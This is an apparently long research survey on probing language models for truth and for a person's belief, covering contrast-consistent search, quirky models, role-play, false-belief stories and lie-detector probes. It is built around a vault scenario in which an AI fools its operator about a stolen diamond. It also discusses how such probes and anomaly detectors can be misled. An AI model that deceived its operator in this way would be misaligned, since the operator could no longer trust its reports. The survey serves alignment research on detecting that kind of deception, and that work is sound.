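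This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that responded only to "Banana" would give both the same probability and do badly on consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can still mislead a probe. Language models sometimes represent combinations of two features along a direction of their own, such as this one:

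| Added word | Text says "positive" | Text says "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

A probe that reads this combination is perfectly consistent, and it labels every review that ends in "Banana" as "positive". Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative", but it doesn't remove the combination.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review was followed by a statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment badly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in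 Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted the review's sentiment well, so the model's activations still contained that information.

In the third experiment, Chinchilla had to choose between two possible topics for a text. The prompt gave three examples of Alice's answers but never stated her opinion about the text. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she disliked capitalism and avoided saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, though the same probes did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer on both kinds of text.

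Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the third result on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, or on two other models. None of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion of companies, and the researchers think the model's size is the most likely reason. But when Mistral-7B answered for itself, its accuracy on companies fell from 96 percent to 39 percent if the prompt described Alice's dislike of them. The description strongly affected the model's answers even though no probe had picked up Alice's likely answer, and a belief variable could go unnoticed in the same way.

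### What the probes had found

The second experiment may not have located a variable for Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether the feature tracks what Alice believes, and that it might only register whether two words match. If Alice thinks a review is positive, the word in her opinion matches the last word of *x*⁺ and differs from the last word of *x*⁻, and the reverse is true if she thinks it is negative. A probe that detected matching words would give the same answers as one that detected her opinion on every review in the experiment.

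Laurito and colleagues' explanation makes the simpler reading more plausible. Whether the words match is the same kind of combination as the one in the table, with Alice's "positive" and "negative" in place of "Banana" and "Shed". The methods found that combination when the words meant nothing, so it would not be surprising if they found one here too.

Another possible reading, which the footnote doesn't mention, is that the probes may have found the model's prediction of what comes next. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice's answers, so the word she used is also the best guess about how the text will end. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related ambiguity in probes trained with labels. If the model gives the correct answer in every training example, the labels cannot distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model is about to give.

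In the third experiment, there is no earlier opinion for the last word to match. But the prompt describes Alice as avoiding the word "company" even when it would be the usual answer, which suggests that she knows what the text is about. The CCS probes that followed her had found, at most, what she would say. The difference between what a person believes and what they say matters for an objective against manipulation, because the AI's reward may depend on either one. For example, an operator may know that the diamond is gone but report it safe to avoid trouble.

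None of the three experiments changed the feature its probe found to see whether the model's output would change, so they also do not show whether the model uses that feature. They are strong evidence that a probe can miss a model's knowledge and find something else, but weak evidence about whether these models have a variable for a character's belief.

Alice's random opinion is still a useful part of the design for anyone looking for a human-belief variable. It agreed with the review's sentiment only half the time, so a probe could not be accurate about both. This avoids the problem of an operator who has always been right, whose beliefs can't be distinguished from the truth. A better test would also express her opinion without the words "positive" and "negative", or would show her evidence and leave the model to infer what she concluded, as experiments with story characters do.

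### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy called cluster normalisation. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels most of what differs between them, including which one is true. They sort these averages into clusters, so that reviews ending in "Banana" should land in one cluster and reviews ending in "Shed" in another. They then normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster:

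(activation − average for that word in that cluster) / standard deviation for that word in that cluster.

Among the "Banana" reviews, the misleading combination is always 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so subtracting the averages removes it. The truth of the text varies within each cluster, so it remains after the subtraction.

| Mistral-7B, film reviews | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | PCA | PCA with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
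|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

These figures are accuracies on the review's sentiment. The method clearly helped with random words. With Alice, it helped CCS but barely affected PCA.

Laurito and colleagues say that cluster normalisation does not separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge of someone it is simulating. They tested this on statements that include common misconceptions. One prompt introduced a Professor Smith who interprets claims literally and avoids popular myths. The accuracy of CCS was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with the professor, and cluster normalisation barely changed either figure. The prompts contained no distracting word for it to remove. The professor prompt seemed to have changed the quality of the knowledge that the probe found, though a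 prompt with the same instructions and no professor did nearly as well, at 0.73.

Someone looking for Alice's opinion could use the same method in reverse. If the clusters separate the reviews she liked from those she disliked, a review's cluster indicates her opinion of it. Because the averages combine both endings, this reading would not depend on whether two words match. But it might depend only on whether the word "positive" appears after her name.

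*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including some that use prompts instead of probes, and found that the original problem persists. The researchers gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each of many school maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. A person's agreement seems to be more prominent in the model than these superficial features.

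Opinions can also mislead these methods when no character is present. Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual correctness of political statements, and all but one type of method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The accompanying summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that on another dataset one method marked all politically liberal answers as correct.

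Researchers still use and extend CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on it and treats its output as the model's internal estimate of the truth. The theorems don't support that interpretation, which would need separate evidence for each model and dataset.

### A few truth-like features, or very many

Burns had expected that a probe might find what a human would say instead of what the model believes. He hoped that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, which behave logically in the way beliefs should. Researchers could then list them all and pick out the model's own view. For example, on questions no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should be near 50 percent, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident. Burns thought there might be two to eight candidates, and that even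 a thousand would be manageable.

Farquhar and colleagues expect many more such features. A model that predicts internet text can use superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as knowledge, so adding consistency conditions would not single out the model's own beliefs. This is a conceptual argument, and they did not count such features in their experiments.

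The two sides disagree less than it seems. Burns was counting features that a model represents all the time, and he accepted that it might represent a particular celebrity's opinion if prompted to. Farquhar and colleagues count every feature that a model can represent when a text makes it relevant.

Recent evidence shows that there is more than one such feature but does not settle how many. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe for what people of a past era believed, and found that its direction was nearly at right angles to that of a truth probe. According to the same paper, truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some had found the right feature. A combination of PCA directions avoided the political distraction but failed on a different dataset of online comments.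 Their method only partly tests Burns's proposal, because it merges the candidates by weighted vote instead of examining them one at a time.

It is also unclear what would count as the model's own view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its usual assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This is unrelated to a human's default belief under a path-specific objective. The definition is workable for experiments, but it equates the model's view with that of another character, the assistant.

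The dispute is about finding the model's knowledge. Its consequences for finding one particular human's belief are different, and neither side spells them out.

If Burns is right, a short list of features would probably include one for what people in general would say. That feature would be easy to find, but it would be the wrong variable for the vault, where the AI's reward depends on what the operator on duty thinks. The AI would represent that operator's belief only when it had a reason to track it. The reward gives it that reason, so researchers would need to look for the belief while the AI was planning for that operator.

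If Farquhar and colleagues are right, the AI is more likely to have a feature for the operator's belief, but also many similar features. The beliefs of the operator, the previous operator and a typical security guard would agree about almost every video. Singling out one of 1,024 candidates takes ten yes-or-no questions even if each rules out half of those remaining, and if the candidates nearly always agree, the questions must be about the few cases where they differ. Designers who held the operator's belief at its default value would also be more likely to overlook a similar feature, such as the typical guard's belief, that the AI could still gain by changing.

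Methods that use no labels seem poorly suited to this search. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a successor to CCS that looks for labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. To show its limits, the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better without mentioning this preference. The method did no better than guessing, because one person's unusual opinion is not prominent in a model that has no information about that person.

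But researchers searching for the operator's belief can get labels by asking the operator. Even if the AI has fooled the operator, they can accurately report that they think the diamond is safe. Researchers could stage thefts and false alarms so that the operator's belief often differs from the truth and from other people's beliefs, then train a probe on the operator's reports.

Contrast pairs might help here too. Schouten and Bloem point out that the consistency condition applies to any feature with two values, and that CCS becomes unreliable when the paired texts fail to isolate one feature. Pairs that differed only in what the operator believed, with the diamond's location varied independently, would target the right feature.

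## Models trained or told to hold someone else's view

A probe for the operator's belief would help an objective against manipulation only if the AI represented that belief even when it wasn't speaking for the operator, such as while planning how to guard the diamond. Researchers have tested something close to this by training language models to answer as two different people, then looking for one person's answer while the model gave the other's.

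### Alice adds correctly and Bob does not

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to judge whether sums are right. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice. When it contains the name Bob, they make systematic errors, judging each sum as if the first digit of the correct total were one higher.

| Equation | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
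|---|---|---|
| 3 + 29 = 32 | True | False |
| 3 + 29 = 42 | False | True |
| 1012 + 29 = 1047 | False | False |

They made three quirky versions of each of eight language models, which had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The name always came before the equation for one version and after it for another, while the third version used a mixture of 13 wordings.

Mallen and Belrose aimed to read the correct answer from the model's activations while it answered as Bob. They trained probes only on Alice's easy equations, in which the shorter number has at most two digits, and tested them on Bob's hard equations, in which it has at least four. The vault's owner also has to go from easy cases to hard ones.

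The best of the six probing methods was also one of the simplest. It averages the activations for true equations and for false ones, and takes the difference:

*w* = μ_true − μ_false.

An equation's score is then *h*·*w*, where *h* is its list of activations. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct equation above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 for guessing).

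| Method, tested on hard equations | Name first | Name last | 13 wordings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy equations | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| CCS, trained on all equations | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| The model's own answers as Alice | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

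The first four rows are for prompts with Bob's name. The best probe did almost as well as the models did when answering as Alice, but every probe did worse with the more varied wordings, which are also the most natural.

These are early results on an easy task. Even among random directions in the final layer, 1 percent separated true equations from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.8, after Mallen and Belrose used Alice's easy equations to decide which end of each direction meant "true". A later version of the paper covers 96 models and 12 tasks, including science questions and city populations. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the AUROC lost when the model spoke as Bob, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it was trained on.

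### Reading the view of the person who is not speaking

Mallen and Belrose considered three ways a model might store the two views. It might represent each person's answer only when that person is speaking. It might represent both answers all the time. Or it might always represent the truth, or some typical person's view, and adjust this to suit the speaker.

To find out, they trained a probe to predict Alice's answers on prompts with her name, then applied it to prompts with Bob's name. On equations where the two disagree, the probe mostly still gave Alice's answer. They also did the reverse, which matters more for a belief variable. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers on his prompts still tended to give his answer on Alice's prompts, so his mistaken view was readable even when the prompt didn't ask for it and the model was answering correctly.

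The reverse result was somewhat weaker at the layers that Mallen and Belrose selected automatically. They attribute this to the selection rule, because the two directions looked about equally good across most of the middle layers. In later layers, which are closer to the model's output, probes trained on labels often matched the view of whoever was speaking. The middle layers are therefore a better place to look for a belief that these models don't state.

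When Alice and Bob disagree, reversing Alice's answer gives Bob's, so a probe for Bob's view could be reading only Alice's. The equations that both consider false help to rule this out, because a probe that reversed Alice's answer would call all of them true. Logistic regression probes trained on Alice and on Bob agreed on 78 percent of these equations, so Bob's view was at least partly separate from Alice's.

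Word order doesn't seem to explain the finding either. A language model processes text from left to right, so when the name comes last, the model may compute both answers before reaching it. But the best probe recovered Alice's answer from Bob's prompts about equally well when the name came first.

Mallen and Belrose warn that fine-tuning may have created this arrangement. It probably overwrote some of the model's natural workings, and the model did not have to fit the two views alongside a large amount of other knowledge. They think it implausible that an ordinary language model represents what, for example, Jennifer Aniston knows in most contexts. They suggest adding more characters to find out how many views a model can hold at once, but have not done so.

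The caution applies less to an AI that works for one operator and doesn't need to store everybody's views. Training it with that operator for a long time might give the operator's view a permanent place in the model, much as fine-tuning seems to have done for Bob's. That is a reason to run the experiment on such an AI, though it isn't evidence about the result.

### Detecting Bob by his name

Mallen and Belrose also trained detectors on Alice's easy equations to flag anything unusual. This is a simple version of the mechanistic anomaly detection that Christiano proposed for ELK. The detectors distinguished Bob's hard equations from Alice's almost perfectly, with an average AUROC above 0.98 for every type of probe.

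Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were reacting to the names. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names for reliable characters and 16 for unreliable ones, and tested the detectors on names absent from their training. Detection became harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one. On Llama 3.1 8B, detection remained very good for arithmetic, but on other subjects the average AUROC was below 0.8 and often close to chance.

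The detectors also worked about as well on questions to which both kinds of character give the same answer. In one typical case, the AUROC was 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on the rest. The detectors had apparently picked up on who was speaking, or how the model was working out the answer, rather than whether the answer was wrong. A representation of the person can thus easily be mistaken for a representation of what the person thinks. This doesn't undermine the earlier result about Bob's unvoiced view, because those probes had to separate true from false among prompts with the same name.

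### Speaking as Darwin

Quirky models learn an invented person's mistakes from thousands of examples. A language model has already read a great deal about what real people used to believe, and Sturgeon, Africa and Black made use of this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B speak as 15 characters from the past, of whom ten were historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five were types such as an Athenian chronicler. They used four methods:

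- a prompt that describes the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never give the name
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice
- Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about themselves.

For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They matched these by topic with 120 false statements that the character would have known were false. A truth probe then scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

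Fine-tuning on the character's answers changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's truth scores. The model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but the scores for the period's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. When the researchers presented one of the false beliefs as the model's own statement and then objected that many experts disagreed, the model defended it only 14 percent of the time. It often backed down while staying in character.

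Open Character Training had a larger effect. Truth scores rose by 0.12, and the model defended the false beliefs 62 percent of the time. Whether a model only plays a person or adopts that person's view therefore seems to depend on the training. If training moves the model's own truth reading towards the character's view, a probe for one will be more likely to pick up the other.

### A direction for the beliefs of an era

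Sturgeon and colleagues next asked whether "Darwin would have believed this" is the same property inside the model as "this is true". They trained a probe to separate the false statements a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was right 95.2 percent of the time. They compared its direction with that of the truth probe:

cos θ = (*w*_era · *w*_truth) / (‖*w*_era‖ ‖*w*_truth‖) = −0.003.

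This is an angle of about 90.2 degrees. Two random directions would typically have a cosine of around 0.023, so the two probes are no more aligned than expected by chance.

The result is good evidence that the era probe had not simply learned the truth direction again. But the design makes a right angle between the two probes' directions fairly likely. Both groups of statements are false, and the truth probe gave them similar raw scores, −1.10 and −0.97, so the truth direction would be of little use to a probe trained to separate them.

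This result is weaker evidence that the model stores what Darwin believed. The researchers generated the two groups with different instructions, one asking for superseded theories and genuine misconceptions, the other for fabricated events and errors that people of the time had already exposed. A probe could separate the groups by detecting famous old theories, even if the model didn't represent who believed them. A better test would use the same statement about the aether but change the speaker from Darwin to a present-day physicist.

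One comparison varied whose life the model was given facts about. Giving Llama facts about a character's life lowered the truth scores of that character's false beliefs by 0.88 less than those of the matched falsehoods. Facts about the other 14 characters' lives still produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts produced a gap of about 0.35. Most of the effect in Llama came from describing the lives of people from the past in general, and only a small part came from the particular person. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only the biography of the character who held the beliefs had a positive effect.

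Even these figures may be unreliable. The Llama margins appear to come from the model's 30th layer, where a truth probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text. The probe worked well on such text at layer 56, which the researchers used for their main results. They also acknowledge that a truth probe might measure something different on plausible old theories than on the simple facts it was trained on.

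### A false belief that the model need not voice

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* placed the test statements in the user's turn, so the model had not necessarily endorsed them. Scoring them in the model's own turn made little difference. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* collected 8,916 answers that models produced themselves, either as a helpful assistant or as characters such as a flat-earther.

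Many existing probes seemed to detect the characters' falsehoods, but every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so the probes could have been detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the same character's prompt, one probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. A new probe, trained partly on correct answers that disobeyed an instruction to be wrong, scored 0.98 in both tests. A probe for the operator's belief would likewise need the operator's prompt or identity held constant while the belief varies.

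Another of their tests is closer to the vault example. The prompt says that a character, Nora, privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. Several probes still ranked 42 above 13 every time, while others did so less reliably. So a model can represent the truth while its prompt describes somebody's private mistake. But nobody trained a probe to find Nora's mistake, and such a probe could succeed just by matching the 13 in the answer to the 13 in the prompt. The test with Alice's opinions of films had the same weakness.

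Truth readings can also change with context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context had a sizeable effect on a statement's position along truth directions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed conversations involving role-play to a Gemma model. The readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's subject could change dramatically. This is a problem for the vault, where the important questions are about the situation the AI and the operator are discussing. If a probe were calibrated on general facts, the operator might not notice that its reading of the diamond had drifted towards somebody's opinion.

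### Views that never change

Bob's answer depends only on the equation, which makes it more like a belief if shown than an actual belief. No explanation, demonstration or telephone call ever changes how Bob adds. If *B* is Bob's view of an equation, then

*B*ₐ = *B*_ā

for every action *a* the AI might take, and a path-specific objective would have no effect. Darwin's beliefs are fixed too, because the prompt places him in about 1882 and leaves him there.

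The quirky models show that a network can represent a mistaken view it isn't expressing in its answers, and the role-play study shows that a network can distinguish an era's beliefs from other falsehoods. Neither shows that a network updates its representation of a real person's belief when that person learns something. The studies also didn't alter the representations they found to see whether the model's predictions changed. Mallen and Belrose suggest altering Alice's representation while the model answers as Bob.

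Their models could also help test whether a probe for Bob's view tracks changes in his beliefs. A researcher could fine-tune a model on prompts in which somebody sometimes explains Bob's mistake to him, after which he adds correctly. The researcher would then have the model answer as Alice, state in the prompt that somebody has just explained Bob's mistake to him, and apply the probe. If the probe still gave the old wrong answer, it would be detecting Bob's former rule for adding rather than his current belief.

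## Stories in which a character is mistaken

Bob adds the same way whatever he is shown, but the vault operator's belief depends on what the operator has seen. Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand this dependence, and researchers have given the same task to language models. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't.

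| Version | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The last two columns agree in only half the rows, so a probe that tracks the truth would predict Noor's belief no better than chance. Whether she saw the swap doesn't predict her belief by itself either, because she believes one statement in each version. Her belief depends on the combination of whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe cannot compute this combination, so it can succeed only if the network's activations already contain it.

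### Separate readings for the character and the reader

Zhu and colleagues studied two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, using stories from BigToM, a collection of false-belief tests. They gave the models a story followed by a statement and, at the end of the text, recorded the activations of each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true, as an all-knowing reader would judge it, and another to predict whether the character believed it.

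In Mistral, the truth could be predicted accurately from many heads, with 97.8 percent accuracy for the best. Most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance. A small group in the middle layers did better, and the best of these reached 78.3 percent, averaged over 100 splits of the data. That head was right on 76.2 percent of the stories in which the character was mistaken, so the easier stories do not account for its score. Probes with an extra hidden layer were more accurate overall, but they are weaker evidence because they can combine the two facts themselves.

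The probe might still depend on the form of the stories. BigToM states whether the character noticed the change, and a network could combine that sentence with the facts without representing a belief in any wider sense. Zhu and colleagues partly addressed this with a second collection, ToMi, in which the reader must infer what a character saw from who had left the room. Heads that did well on one collection tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86.

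### Pushing the models towards a character's view

Mistral's own answers had the same bias towards the facts. It answered 95 percent of questions correctly when the character had seen the change and only 33 percent when the character had missed it. Zhu and colleagues then tried to alter these answers by adding

α σ θ

to the output of the most informative heads as the model wrote its answer. Here θ is a direction taken from a probe, σ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength of the push.

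| Push applied to Mistral | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last direction came from a probe that predicted truth and belief together. Pushing along it also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what mistaken characters would do next from 30 to 40 percent, and left its score on a general knowledge test almost unchanged. The direction therefore seems to be related to characters' viewpoints in particular.

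The same kind of push helped DeepSeek less. It raised accuracy on mistaken characters from 47 to 74 percent but lowered accuracy on informed characters from 73 to 63 percent, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. Some of the effect may be that the model became more likely to call any character mistaken.

Even in Mistral, the push was the same for every story. It made the model more likely to answer from Noor's point of view, but it didn't set her belief to "oat milk" or "almond milk". A path-specific objective has to set the content of the operator's belief. The direction for the character's belief alone looks closest to what such an objective would need, but pushing along it changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal about the facts may have overpowered it.

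### How a model works out what is in Bob's bottle

These experiments show that a character's belief is partly readable, but not how the model arrives at it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They wrote a set of very regular stories called CausalToM. In one, another character named Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The instructions tell the model that people have beliefs only about what they have done or watched, and to answer "unknown" otherwise. Llama answered about 95 percent of the questions about characters' beliefs correctly.

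When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model proceeds as follows:

1. It tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the tags for Bob and the bottle next to the tag for the first drink. It does the same for Carla, the cup and the second drink at the word "coffee".
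3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their tags reach the end of the prompt. They match the tags stored at "beer", and the model retrieves the tag "first drink".
4. The model uses this tag to find the word "beer" and gives it as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks, because the model returns to an earlier word to fetch information stored there.

They tested this account by copying activations between stories. In one test, the right answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink. The other story mentioned different drinks, and its right answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the other story into the original. When the copy came from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea", as it would if those layers already held the word. When it came from layers 34 to 52, the model answered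 "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this because those layers should hold only the tag "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. The result held consistently across 80 pairs of stories. It is much stronger evidence than an accurate probe, since it is hard to think of another reason for the model to answer "beer".

Other stories add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", after which Bob should know about the coffee too. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates a marker at this sentence and uses it at later words to retrieve information about the person Bob can watch. They speculate that this information is Carla's tag. To test the marker, they took a story in which one character could not watch the other and replaced the sentence's activations with those from a story in which the character could. The answer changed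 from "unknown" to the name of the drink when they did this at layers 10 to 23. After layer 31, copying the activations of the question and answer had the same effect. Between layers 23 and 31, neither copy worked alone, but both together did, which suggests that the model was matching the two.

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct followed the same steps, so the procedure is not limited to one size or family of model. All three models date from 2024, however, and had trouble with longer stories. None consistently answered correctly when there were three characters and some could watch others.

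No character in CausalToM is mistaken. Each character handles only their own container, so they either know what is in a container or have no belief about it. The evidence on false beliefs comes from a smaller set of tests on BigToM stories like Noor's. Llama seemed to use similar steps there, in similar layers, but different directions carried the tags. Prakash and colleagues consider these results preliminary. If they hold up, a researcher who found the right directions in one kind of story could not assume that they would work in another.

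### A procedure compared with a node

In the causal graph of the vault, the operator's belief is a single node, so setting it changes all of the consequences at once.

Prakash and colleagues found no such place for Bob's belief. As Llama reads the story, it stores who filled what and who could watch whom, and it combines these records when a question requires it. In layers 34 to 52, the end of the prompt holds something like the value of Bob's belief, but only for the current question, so changing it there would change only that answer. If the next question were what Bob would pour for a customer who wanted beer, the model would presumably work out his belief again from the original records.

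Designers could instead change the records, as Prakash and colleagues did by exchanging the activations at the two drink words. The model then named the other drink. But the model probably also uses the record at "beer" to determine what the bottle really contains. Prakash and colleagues asked only about beliefs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the exchange would also have changed the model's answer about the real contents. If it would, the method fails the requirement that designers can change the operator's belief without moving the diamond.

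The sentence about who can watch whom is more promising. Replacing its activations changed what one character knew without changing the record of what the other had done. The equivalent in the vault would be to change the AI's record of what the operator had watched. Designers might obtain a default belief by letting the AI run its usual procedure on what the operator would have seen under the default action. They would have to do this at every point where the AI's forecast uses the operator's belief, because there would be no single node to set.

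Like a human simulator, the procedure works out a belief from evidence. But the evidence is what Bob himself did or watched, so the result is his actual belief, the kind that an objective against manipulation needs.

### A character behind a closed door

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) controlled what a character sees more exactly than a written story can. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with written descriptions, in which two figures move between three rooms on a small grid. In each pair of videos, the main character's door is open in one, so the character can see what happens next, and closed in the other. Because the scene is a simple simulation, they also have a precise record of everything each figure could see.

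With both video and text, GPT-4o was right on 100 percent of the closed-door stories and 6.2 percent of the open-door ones. It apparently treated nearly all characters as mistaken, whereas Mistral had treated most as informed. People scored 99.9 percent on both kinds of story. A test with only closed-door stories would have made GPT-4o look perfect. A probe for the operator's belief could likewise get a misleadingly high score if every test case involved a deceived operator.

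Li and colleagues probed and steered the attention heads of two smaller models, much as Zhu and colleagues had done. The share of pairs in which LLaVA-Next-Video got both versions right rose from 0.8 to 22 percent, still below the 25 percent that independent guesses would give. Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 26.6 to 60.4 percent on open doors and stayed at about 97 percent on closed ones. The paper reports that Qwen2-VL got both versions right in 31.2 percent of pairs, but those accuracies imply at least 57.8 percent, so one of the figures must be wrong.

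The probes also may not have detected what the character believed. Li and colleagues trained them to separate examples with the right viewpoint and the right conclusion from examples where either was wrong. A probe could do this by detecting correct reasoning about the character, or a mismatch between the video and the text.

### Beliefs that researchers built in

Researchers can build a model with explicit variables for beliefs instead of looking for beliefs inside a network. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) did this for people deciding whether to flee a wildfire. The model's six yes-or-no beliefs are that the fire will damage the person's home or neighbourhood, that it might injure or kill the person, and that it might injure or kill other people or animals. A language model turns descriptions of what the person saw and heard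 into evidence for or against each belief. The model also learns a score for each pair of beliefs, so that one can make the other more or less likely.

At each step *t*, the model combines two probabilities:

P(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ | *b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) = P(*a*ₜ | *b*ₜ) × P(*b*ₜ | *b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where *o*ₜ is what the person observes, *b*ₜ is the set of six beliefs and *a*ₜ is what the person does. The observation appears only in the second probability. A warning from the fire service can therefore affect the predicted action only by changing the beliefs, exactly as in a causal graph where the belief is the only route from evidence to action.

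Chen and colleagues tested this route by holding the observations fixed and flipping beliefs just before the model predicted an action. Flipping beliefs that the model rated below 20 or above 80 percent likely changed the person's predicted immediate reaction in 65 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for beliefs rated between 40 and 60 percent. They conclude that the beliefs the model is confident about matter most to its predictions. However, part of the difference comes from the size of the change, since flipping a confident belief shifts its probability by at least 80 percentage points and flipping an uncertain one shifts it by only 50 to 60. Some effect was also to be expected, because the model has no other route from observations to actions.

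Whether these six variables represent what people believed is much less certain. Chen and colleagues trained the model on what wildfire survivors had observed and done, but not on what they had believed. They then compared the model's values for the six variables with the survivors' survey answers. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the rank correlations were between 0.18 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that the model put people in exactly the right order. Yet the same version correctly predicted 92 percent of final decisions about whether to evacuate.

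In a further test, Chen and colleagues removed the term that ties each variable to the ordinary meaning of its label, and all six correlations became negative. The variable labelled "my home would be damaged" was higher for people who had been less worried about their homes. Accuracy on immediate reactions rose from 84 to 87 percent, though accuracy on final decisions fell from 92 to 86 percent. A variable can thus control a model's predictions and be easy to set, yet mean the opposite of its label. Designers who fixed such a variable at a person's default belief would be using the wrong value.

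### Readings that shift with the wording

Representations of other people's beliefs also seem less stable than representations of the facts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Bortoletto and colleagues on several families of language models. The models' representation of the facts, as an all-knowing reader would see them, changed fairly little when the prompt changed, but their representation of what somebody else believed was sensitive to the prompt's wording, including changes that should have made no difference.

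The wildfire model has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues normally phrased its prompts in the first person. When they switched to the third person, its correlation with people's answers for "I might become injured" fell from 0.30 to 0.10. Its accuracy in predicting final decisions fell from 92 to 84 percent, but barely changed for immediate reactions.

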